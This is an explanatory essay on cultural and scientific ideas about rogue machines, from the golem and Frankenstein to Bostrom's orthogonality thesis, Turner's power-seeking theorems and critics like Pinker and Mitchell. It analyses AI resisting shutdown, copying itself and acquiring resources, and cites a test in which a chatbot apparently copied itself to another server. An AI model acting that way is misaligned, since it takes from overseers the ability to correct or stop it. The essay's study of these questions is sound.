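# Psychological and cultural origins of fears about rogue machines

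## Stories of machines that turn on their makers

A rogue machine is one that acts, for whatever reason, against the interests or commands of the people it is meant to serve. Storytellers have imagined such machines for centuries, and scientists and philosophers now warn that real ones may appear. Many critics reply that these warnings repeat the stories, which were always about what people have done to one another and what they expect in return.

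Critics explain the fear of evil machines in different ways. Some argue that people who want to dominate, or whose societies have dominated others, assume that any stronger being would want the same. This is projection, or seeing one's own traits, wishes or impulses in something else. Psychoanalysts use the word for impulses that a person disowns, but in a plainer sense it means assuming that others are like oneself. Other critics point to guilt. They argue that people who live off the labour of servants or slaves expect revenge, and that they fear the same from machines, their newest servants. A third group argues that the hostile robot stands for the helplessness of depending on systems that people cannot steer and that somebody else owns.

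On a rival view, the danger may be real and require no malice, meaning a desire to harm or rule others for its own sake. Most of what researchers, philosophers and campaigners have written about severe harm from advanced AI does not assume malice. In Fast Company Middle East, a scholar quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. The scholar still wonders whether AI's critics have taken too much from popular culture. Whether that suspicion is fair depends partly on what happens in the stories.

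### From the golem to Skynet

The oldest artificial servants in Western literature are obedient. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants with intelligence and voices who serve him faithfully. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on workshops held in 2017 and 2018, treats them as the oldest known story of something like AI. Talos, the bronze giant of Crete, also does his job, which is to throw stones at pirates. Fear appears in later stories, such as the medieval rumour that the scholar Roger Bacon had a bronze head that could answer any question. Such tales tend to end with someone, sometimes a terrified layman, smashing the head, and their moral is that mortals should not meddle with divine power.

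In the early versions of the Jewish legend, the golem, a clay man whom a rabbi brings to life with holy words, does not rebel, although writers on robots often name it as the ancestor of the machine that does. Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* quotes a 1674 account by the German scholar Christoph Arnold. The makers write *emeth*, "truth", on the golem's forehead. It starts small but grows every day until it is bigger than anyone in the house and a threat to them all. They then rub out the first letter, which leaves *meth*, "dead", and the golem collapses into clay. Arnold also tells of a Polish rabbi who waited until his golem was too tall for him to reach its forehead. He ordered it to pull off his boots, and when it obeyed and bent down, he wiped away the letter and died under the falling clay.

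The Jewish Virtual Library likewise says the golem must be returned to dust because he develops dangerous natural powers and will otherwise overpower the household. In these versions he is dangerous because of his size and strength, and he has no wish to use either against anyone. Jewish Renaissance (2021) describes him as formidable in body but "without agency of its own".

The story of the raging golem is much younger, and so is its link with Prague. People usually credit Rabbi Judah Loew, who died in 1609, with making the golem, but *Golem Revival* (Humanities, 2008) notes that neither Loew's own works nor those of his contemporaries and disciples mention one. The tale appears in the first third of the nineteenth century, with a golem who fetches water and chops wood. *How the Golem Came to Prague* (Dekel and Gurley, 2013) also dates it to the first half of that century. By 1890, in a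 retelling by the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz, summarised by the Jewish Museum Berlin, the golem guards the ghetto and does the heavy work until one day he flies into a rage, smashes buildings and uproots trees. The rabbi pulls the magic word out of his mouth and resolves never to make such a servant again. Because the story is so recent and states no grievance even for this golem, it is poor evidence that people have always expected their creations to revolt.

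The Royal Society's write-up calls Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) the paradigm of unnatural creations rising against their makers, though its creature is made of flesh. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with artificial workers wiping out humanity. The plot later became so familiar that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov named the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex".

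Isaac Asimov introduced the term "Frankenstein complex" in his story "Little Lost Robot" in March 1947, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster*. He defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", as quoted on an Aberystwyth University page on technophobia. Because the definition calls the fear unreasoning, it leaves no room for the fear to be well founded. In 1964 Asimov complained that earlier magazine writers had known only one robot plot, repeated over and over, in which robots were created and destroyed their creator.

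Critics disagree about whether Asimov was right. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* finds little sign of such a complex in stories from around 1940, when he began his own and sympathetic robots were in fashion. In "Helen O'Loy" (1938) a man marries the ideal mechanical woman. In Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939) armed men hunt the robot Adam Link over an accidental death, and Adam works out why after he finds a copy of *Frankenstein*. However, Roslynn Haynes, a historian of scientists in fiction, writes in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract from her 2017 book, that robots in fiction are threats with few exceptions and that Binder was innovative because he broke the pattern. Both judgments rest on wide reading rather than a count of stories. According to the encyclopedia, the mood darkened again after 1945, when the atom bomb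 made people suspicious of technology, and lightened in the late 1950s. If so, the fear in the stories rises and falls with events, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed reflex.

Two of the best-known rogue machines come from film. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills almost the whole crew once it learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, HAL breaks down because it is designed to report accurately but has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage. *The Terminator* (1984) introduced Skynet, a military AI that starts a nuclear war.

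### Revenge, takeover and literal obedience

These plots differ in why the creature does harm, which matters because guilt and projection can explain a story only to the extent that its creature has human motives.

The first kind of story is about revenge, and *Frankenstein* is the model. Victor Frankenstein flees from his creature on the night it wakes. The encyclopedia's entry on the novel stresses that the creature is gentle at first. It learns to speak by secretly watching a family, who drive it off when it shows itself. It then asks Victor for a companion of its own kind. Victor agrees but tears the half-finished female apart, and the creature murders his closest friend and then his bride. The killings are malicious, since the creature wants Victor to suffer and has nothing else to gain, but Victor caused most of that malice. The guilt explanation fits this plot best. Psychoanalytic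 critics go further and treat the creature as Victor's own disowned violence.

In a takeover plot, the machine turns on people because they are in its way and it is stronger or cleverer than they are, not because anyone has wronged it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about self-reproducing and evolving machines, identifies the most prominent theme in the early writing, from the novelist Samuel Butler in the 1860s onwards, as machines evolving until they replace humans as the dominant intelligent species. Most of the writers thought this process was inevitable. In Harl Vincent's pulp story "Rex" (1934), a robot conquers the world and is about to remake humans in the image of robots when his regime falls.

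Skynet's takeover in *The Terminator* is the one most people know. The American military puts the AI in charge of its weapons. Skynet becomes self-aware and, according to *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024), perceives humans as a threat. It launches the missiles and then sends machines to hunt the survivors. A soldier in the film warns that the Terminator, one of these hunters, feels no pity, remorse or fear, but Skynet itself is acting in self-defence. The film is consistent with two views of that motive. A critic who thinks such stories project human motives onto machines can fairly argue that Skynet behaves like a frightened general, and that only a human being would write a new mind that way. Someone who takes the stories as warnings can answer that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches you off.

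Literal obedience is the least famous of the three plots and the most awkward for the critics. The classic example is Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797). While the sorcerer is out, his apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath. The broom fills the bath, but the apprentice has forgotten the word that stops the spell, and the broom keeps pouring. He splits it with an axe, and then both halves fetch water. The house is flooding when the sorcerer comes home and ends the spell. Goethe took the plot from Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century CE, whose magician uses a pestle instead of a broom. The story is therefore about fifteen centuries older than Arnold's golem. Its servant has no mind, so it cannot be malicious. It does what the apprentice told it to do, and he has no way to tell it to stop when the bath is full.

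The modern version is Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, which had printed "Little Lost Robot" four months earlier. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids, finds that he has new competitors in town, humanoids whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them visits his office and asks him to sign over his property, because human enterprise is no longer necessary. When he drives through a stop light, another tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that he need not fear the humanoids, because they cannot injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to someone else.

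The rest of the plot also follows from the motto. The humanoids must keep people happy as well as safe, so they drug the unhappy or operate on their brains. Sledge, the old man who invented them in the hope of ending war, tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him too, and he wakes up cheerful. Underhill ends the story with his hands folded, since the humanoids have left him nothing to do. They rule people only as a means of guarding them, and no step in the plot requires ill will. Williamson gives them soft, coaxing voices that make a reader's skin crawl, and many readers must have sensed malice in them, but the horror doesn't depend on it.

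Asimov had proposed a cure for the Frankenstein complex. His robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. According to Robohub's *The original I, Robot had a Frankenstein complex*, his characters credit the Laws with giving people the confidence to get over their neurosis. The Prime Directive in Williamson's story is close to that First Law, and the harm comes from machines that follow it too well. Asimov's own plots often depend on the Laws misfiring. As Kanta Dihal, a researcher on AI narratives at Cambridge, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!"

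Guilt and projection explain little here, because the broom has neither a grievance nor desires. The control explanation fits, because the apprentice cannot stop what he started, but Hawking's warning fits equally well. Someone who dreads this plot may be expressing a general sense of helplessness, or may have noticed that instructions leave things out.

### Cave and Dihal's survey of 300 works

The plots above are a selection, and a critic can always pick examples that fit a theory. For a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Dihal, both at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes about intelligent machines, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their humanity as they become more machine than human. They hope for ease and fear becoming obsolete. They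 hope that machines will gratify their desires and fear that they will then prefer machines to other people. They hope that AI weapons will let them dominate their enemies and fear that the weapons will turn on them in an uprising.

Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. Machines that do all the work are good for people who still decide how to live, but disastrous for people whom nobody needs. An AI army protects a country only as long as it follows orders. The same machine can fulfil the hope or the fear depending on who controls it, so Cave and Dihal call the hopes unstable. An analysis reported at the Royal Society's workshops gives this idea some independent support. It used a database of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

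In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then showed the eight ideas separately, in random order, to a sample of 1,078 people weighted to represent the United Kingdom. They asked which ideas people had heard of and how concerned or excited each one made them.

| Hope and its paired fear | Had heard of the hope / the fear | Concerned by the hope / the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality / Inhumanity | 19% / 13% | 21% / 38% |
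| Ease / Obsolescence | 53% / 55% | 13% / 51% |
| Gratification / Alienation | 16% / 20% | 30% / 51% |
| Dominance / Uprising | 30% / 44% | 34% / 45% |

Respondents were about equally familiar with the hope and the fear in each pair, except that many more knew of the uprising than of dominance, the hope that supposedly leads to it. Two of the supposed hopes, gratification and dominance, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents saw that the good outcome could lead to the bad one.

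For the uprising item, respondents read that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", with no mention of revolt, hostility or killing. The 45 per cent who said that this concerned them were reacting to a difference in power, so the figure cannot show how many Britons fear a malicious machine. Cave and colleagues also acknowledge that they mistakenly put relationships and socialising in the obsolescence item instead of the alienation item, which blurs the results for both.

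The 300 works represent only the English-speaking West, and Cave and colleagues say that attitudes to AI vary between cultures. The sorting depends on two readers' judgement of what each work is about, and using a scheme that pairs every hope with a fear makes them likely to find pairs. The survey cannot show how common each plot is unless the 300 works are a fair sample of everything written, which would be hard to establish for any collection that mixes novels, films and non-fiction. The scheme also has no obvious place for stories like that of the broom, which causes harm by obeying. Williamson's humanoids fall under two headings, because they make people obsolete and take power from them, but neither heading covers the fact that they did this by following their instructions.

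## The argument that machines could be dangerous without malice

Scientists and philosophers have warned about powerful machines for almost as long as novelists have written about machine takeovers. Some of the warnings cite the novels, and critics who think the warnings are old stories in technical language can point to those citations. But the scientists mostly borrowed the plots without the malicious machines. Even the earliest warnings are about machines with no ill will toward people, and later writers have developed them into an argument whose steps a reader can check.

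### From Butler's letter to Good's ultraintelligent machine

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist, had written it to apply the theory of evolution to machinery. He noted that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and argued that by improving every kind of machine, people were breeding the species that would one day replace them as rulers of the earth.

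Butler expects the machines that succeed humanity to have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". He thinks they will keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly, because they will still need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines. He adds that people will probably be better off than in their present wild state. He nevertheless calls for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort, and says that if people can no longer wage it, they are already slaves.

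The letter is partly a joke (it mentions the prospect of "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but its reasoning is clear enough. People gradually lose the power to decide by spending more and more of their working lives looking after machines. In the letter, neither the people nor the machines intend this.

Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited in a lecture in 1951. Turing said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another talk from 1951, in which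 Turing supposed that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that the species would still feel "greatly humbled".

Turing does not explain why the machines would take control. He goes directly from their being cleverer to their being in charge, so readers who want a motive have to supply their own. Critics suspect that these readers assume the machines share the human wish to dominate.

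Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained how machines could be dangerous without malice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and correct it. His counterexample was a checkers program that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had written it, sometimes with tactics its author had not foreseen. He argued that speed added to the danger, because a fast machine may finish a task long before anyone understands what it was doing.

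Wiener illustrated the danger with Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. If the apprentice had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library, he might have drowned first. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may likewise go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A military machine that has learned from a badly scored war game may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

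In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener made the point again with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that he has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener wrote that such magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally.

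The fairy tales illustrate the argument, but it does not depend on them. The factory owner goes bankrupt because his instruction left out something he cared about. Wiener was less careful than later writers to exclude malice, however. His 1960 list of tales about literal-minded magic includes a malicious genie who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, and the same article compares machines to clever slaves who end up controlling their masters.

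I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted in 1959 that once machines could design machines there would be an "explosion", after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

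Good (1962) gave two answers to the question of whether a machine can have a goal. He wrote that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated", and that machines could perhaps feel pleasure and pain. The argument that machines could be dangerous without malice needs only the first answer. A homing missile has a goal in the sense that it corrects its course whenever it drifts away from its target, whether or not it feels anything.

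Three years later Good published the passage that people usually quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and he thought it "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. In 1962 he had already remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself. Good therefore allowed for machines with something like a human vice, but the explosion he predicted did not require one, and a selfish machine would delay it.

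### Yudkowsky against the bug-eyed monster

By the 2000s, people who warned about AI were using science fiction as a source of mistakes to avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and one of the best-known voices on the subject, wrote a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) starts from anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. For most of evolutionary history, every powerful intelligence that people met was another person, so they came to predict other minds by imagining themselves in the other's place, a method that goes wrong with anything that isn't human.

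In the film *The Matrix* (1999), the program Agent Smith is cool and blank at first, but while interrogating a human prisoner he voices his disgust with humanity, and his face shows it as a human face would. Pulp magazine covers used to show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would be attracted to the same women as the artist. Both examples give nonhuman minds human emotions or desires, but Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

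Yudkowsky, who thinks AI could destroy humanity, makes the same complaint about projection as the critics, in its plainer sense. Projection can make people too relaxed as well as too frightened. The path to catastrophe he finds most obvious starts with researchers who believe, without good reason, that their machine will be friendly.

He adds a warning that applies to his own side. Suppose someone tells the magazine artist that an insect has no reason to desire human women. The artist replies that an advanced alien would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. The reasoning sounds neutral, but the artist went looking for it to defend a picture that already existed. A critic can bring the same charge against AI risk discourse as a whole, arguing that people first imagined machines that want to rule and, when others explained why a machine would have no such wish, decided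 that it would want power as a means to something else. Defenders have to reply that the reasoning holds up for someone who never imagined such machines in the first place.

Discussions of AI risk have since commonly begun by rejecting the idea of a hostile machine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. They write that words like ambition and resentment are convenient for describing a system that plans and negotiates, but make the danger seem to depend on the machine becoming hostile. They would rather ask what objective the system is pursuing, what actions it can take and whether anyone can intervene in time.

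### Any goal, and the same few means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide public. He defends two theses in the paper. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent agent could therefore have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

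Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is narrower than people often assume. It is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he says explicitly that it does not show how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. He also allows for odd exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with malice, since hating humanity is one of the goals an intelligent agent could have. It means only that intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it, whether kindness or the urge to dominate.

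Someone who believes in objective moral facts may answer that a clever enough mind would discover them and act on them. Bostrom replies that if David Hume was right that a belief about what is good moves nobody to act without an accompanying desire, a machine could know all the moral facts and ignore them. If Hume was wrong, a machine could still be superb at planning while lacking the faculty people use to grasp moral facts. Some philosophers might not call such a machine fully rational, but it would be no less powerful. The question is still open, since Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats moral realism as one of four directions from which to test the theory. However, sceptics about AI risk don't usually rely on this objection. When Yudkowsky invited the economist Bryan Caplan to deny any of a list of statements, Caplan (2016) agreed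 at once that AIs are not "automatically nice".

A machine that only counted sand would be harmless, so the danger has to come from other things it would do to help it count. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people pursue money. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue the same ones. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

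The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the case four years earlier with the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) argues that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Being turned off would stop it from playing chess, so by the standard of playing good chess, allowing that would be a very bad move. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls expecting audiences to discuss how to design such systems safely, but some people instead stood up, red in the face, to dispute the logic.

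This reasoning assumes that the robot weighs everything by a single standard, and Omohundro tries to show why a machine would come to do so. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk, he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive round in circles, wasting time and energy. A theorem in economics shows that an agent is safe from such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising one consistent measure of value. Omohundro expects that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove its inconsistencies until it behaved this way. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that never meets anyone out to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them and may save effort.

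Omohundro also said in the talk that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison doesn't help the argument, because critics accuse people of seeing just that sort of person in machines. Bostrom similarly dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns. They do it because not doing it leads to trouble that gets in the way of most other things they want.

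An agent that starts without malice could still come to want to harm others, for strategic reasons rather than hatred. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with noticing that an agent in a conflict might gain by rewriting its own goals to value retribution and letting its rivals see the change, since a believable threat deters. Such an agent would want to harm whoever had harmed it, even if doing so left it worse off.

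Together, the two theses lead to Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only aim is to make more paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but it could use the atoms in their bodies. Bostrom draws the same conclusion about a machine that calculates the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. It would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more decimals, but if it expected to produce more by destroying people, its behaviour would take "a sinister turn". Bostrom adds that machines that can't easily gather resources, or that have rivals of similar power, may not benefit from expanding.

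### A worked example with four end states

Much of this depends on the claim that most goals favour staying switched on, and a small example shows where the claim comes from.

Suppose a person is about to switch a machine off. If the machine allows it, it stays off for good. If it blocks the switch, it can settle in any one of three rooms. The machine's goal determines how these four outcomes rank, and the machine pursues the best one. It will therefore block the switch if one of the rooms ranks highest, even though its goal contains no wish to survive.

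If the goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, there is a one in four chance that "off" is best and the machine lets the person press the switch. The other three times, one of the rooms is best, so the machine has a reason to stop them. It has become a rogue machine, even though it doesn't fear being off and has nothing against the person.

Swapping end states gives the same figure and shows why it holds. There are 24 ways to rank four things, and six of them have "off" at the top. Swapping "off" with one of the rooms in any of those six gives a ranking in which staying on is best. There are three rooms to swap with, so the six rankings produce all eighteen of the others. With ten rooms, staying on is best in ten cases out of eleven, and with ninety-nine rooms, in ninety-nine out of a hundred. The same reasoning applies to money or tools, which make more end states reachable,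 so having them is better for more of the possible goals.

The assumption that does the work is that the goal is equally likely to favour any end state. AI developers do not draw goals out of a hat. They train their systems to do what people ask, and people sometimes ask a system to stop. The result changes with the assumption:

| What the goal favours | How often staying on is best |
|---|---|
| Each of the four end states equally often | 75% |
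| "Off" as often as the three rooms together | 50% |
| "Off" in 99 cases out of 100 | 1% |
| Some room, always | 100% |

The last row is more realistic than it looks. For a machine whose goal is to finish a job, being switched off will usually be the worst outcome, because the job stays unfinished. So training can push the figure either way, depending on what a system learns from it.

The result also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the three rooms count as a single outcome, "still running", there are only two end states, and spreading the chances evenly over them makes staying on best half the time, although the machine is exactly the same. Because an even spread expresses ignorance about the goal and changes with the way outcomes are grouped, the example cannot give the probability that a real AI system would resist shutdown. It can still show that a machine could have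 a reason to resist without a survival instinct.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and four colleagues formalized this kind of counting in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They considered agents in a simplified world of states and actions. A reward function scores each state, and the agent follows the best possible plan for collecting reward. They proved that if the world has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open. Many worlds in which someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries.

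The symmetry generalises the swap between "off" and a room. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates it with a fork in the road. Going right leads to a copy of everything the agent could reach by going left, plus something extra. Swapping the left branch with its copy turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, and more reward functions favour right overall. Turner defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In the three-room example, if the goal gives each end state a random score between 0 and 1, "off" scores 0.5 on average and the best of the three rooms scores 0.75, so a machine that stays on has more power by this measure.

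These agents always find the best plan, which no real system does, and they seek reward, which real systems may not do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two attempts at a more realistic account. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect from one goal to another. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that a system may learn any of several goals that fit its training equally well, and that such a system is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has also argued that trained systems do not aim at reward, and *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

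Philosophers have also asked how much the theorems would show if every real system met their conditions. An agent can avoid shutdown without taking anything from anyone. In the worked example, the machine blocks one switch and goes to sit in a room. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that Turner and colleagues need a further link between avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity. The link they offer is a conjecture that agents who care about the distant future almost as much as the present will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), worked out which choices an agent would tend to make if its desires were random. He found some bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but not towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that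 this only weakly supports a forecast of catastrophe.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes the theorems as a forecast, but it does not refute the narrower point that a machine may have reason to resist shutdown even if it has no wish to live. Concluding that disaster would follow also requires facts about the goals that real systems acquire and what those systems can do, which theorems of this kind cannot supply.

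### Whether a clever machine would be so stupid

Some critics think the argument fails because the machine it describes makes no sense. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker makes this case against both kinds of AI disaster scenario, in which machines either want to enslave people or ruin them by accident.

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues against the idea that intelligent machines would want to enslave people. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, people confuse the two because evolution gave humans both reasoning and goals such as dominating rivals. His distinction between intelligence and goals is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to show that an intelligent machine need not be friendly. Pinker concludes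 that it need not be tyrannical, so they can both be right. They disagree over whether control would be useful to a machine that did not want it for its own sake, a question Pinker says little about in his essay.

Pinker argues that the story of an accidental disaster refutes itself. In his example, an AI that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The story requires people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires an AI that can work out how to transmute elements but makes an elementary mistake about what its makers meant. Pinker holds that balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, and that engineers could not forget to install them.

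This does weaken the example of the sorcerer's broom. A machine as literal-minded as Wiener's magic would probably be too unintelligent to do much damage outside a factory, and current AI systems are often good at working out what people mean. But Bostrom's version doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. A tax lawyer knows what the legislators meant but still looks for gaps in the law, because the lawyer's job is to save the client money. Similarly, a machine might know exactly what its makers intended and still act on a different goal that it had picked up in training. Pinker himself insists on separating intelligence from motivation, and understanding an intention doesn't by itself motivate a machine to pursue it.

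Pinker's remaining point, about testing, concerns people and institutions. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their twentieth-century peaks, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules. He sees no reason why the same culture of safety should fail with AI. This is a serious reason for optimism about machines that fail visibly and one at a time, but a weaker one about the kind of machine Bostrom describes, which would pass the tests because it cooperates for as long as cooperating serves its goal. Pinker also took comfort from the limits of AI in 2019, when in his view no system could do abstract or stepwise reasoning, but that reassurance no longer holds.

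### Fetching coffee

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes the argument with an everyday example. A friend asked for a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can get in the way. Since people are intelligent and do not behave like this, she thinks the argument rests on a false assumption about how intelligence works.

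Coffee is also the favourite example on the other side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Russell and Mitchell both describe something real. The friend who goes for coffee does take instrumental steps, such as bringing money, looking before crossing the road and trying another café if the first one is shut. But the friend doesn't rob the café, because the consequences would far outweigh the value of the coffee, and because the friend also wants to stay out of prison, get back to work and remain a friend. A machine whose only aim was coffee, and which could take what it liked without consequences, would lack those reasons for stopping.

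Giving a machine a modest goal, such as fetching a single cup of coffee, does not necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check raises its chance of success by less than the last but still raises it, so a machine that maximises that chance keeps checking, and keeps acquiring what it needs for the checks, unless this has a drawback or the resources have a better use.

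The dispute is therefore about what kind of agent people will build. The alarming conclusions follow for a machine that maximises one measure of success and has little else to lose, but much less easily for one that resembles Mitchell's friend, with many goals that limit one another and some sense of when to stop. Mitchell's example shows that an intelligent agent can be like this, since people are. Whether machines will be depends on how developers train them, and the orthogonality thesis makes it unsafe to assume that they will. Häggström lists the messiness of human motives among the challenges to the theory for much the same reason.

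Russell proposes changing the goal so that the robot is unsure what people want. A robot that is certain of its instructions has a reason to protect its off switch, but an unsure one can treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to do something they would dislike, and let them press it. In the worked example, this would move "off" to the top of the ranking whenever people want it there. The proposal makes sense only if resistance comes from the structure of the goal, since making a robot unsure what people want would not obviously help if it resisted out of a lust for power.

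### Whether survival can be a means

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the usual form of the argument to Quanta Magazine. He said that an agent that is intelligent enough and can set its own subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, thinks this reverses the order of survival and goals. In his view, a living cell cares about staying alive because it has to keep rebuilding itself out of its surroundings, and everything else that matters to it matters because of that. A machine would need a body that was precarious in the same way to care about its survival, and survival would then come before any task. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

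The Quanta essay concludes from this that self-preservation cannot be a subgoal, so Hinton's argument fails. But Di Paolo and Hinton are talking about different things. Di Paolo asks what it would take for a machine to value its existence for its own sake, and he may be right that no current system comes close. Bostrom says explicitly that a machine might place no final value on its survival and still have a reason to secure it. A chess program protects its king without caring about it, and it doesn't need a precarious body to do so.

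Di Paolo's objection is a fair criticism of the way some experts talk in public. In a lecture in London in July 2025, Hinton described a test in which a chatbot appeared to copy itself to another server, and told the audience that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". His argument doesn't depend on the chatbot having such feelings, and this language encourages people to imagine a frightened creature when the speaker has shown, at most, that a machine took a step in a plan.

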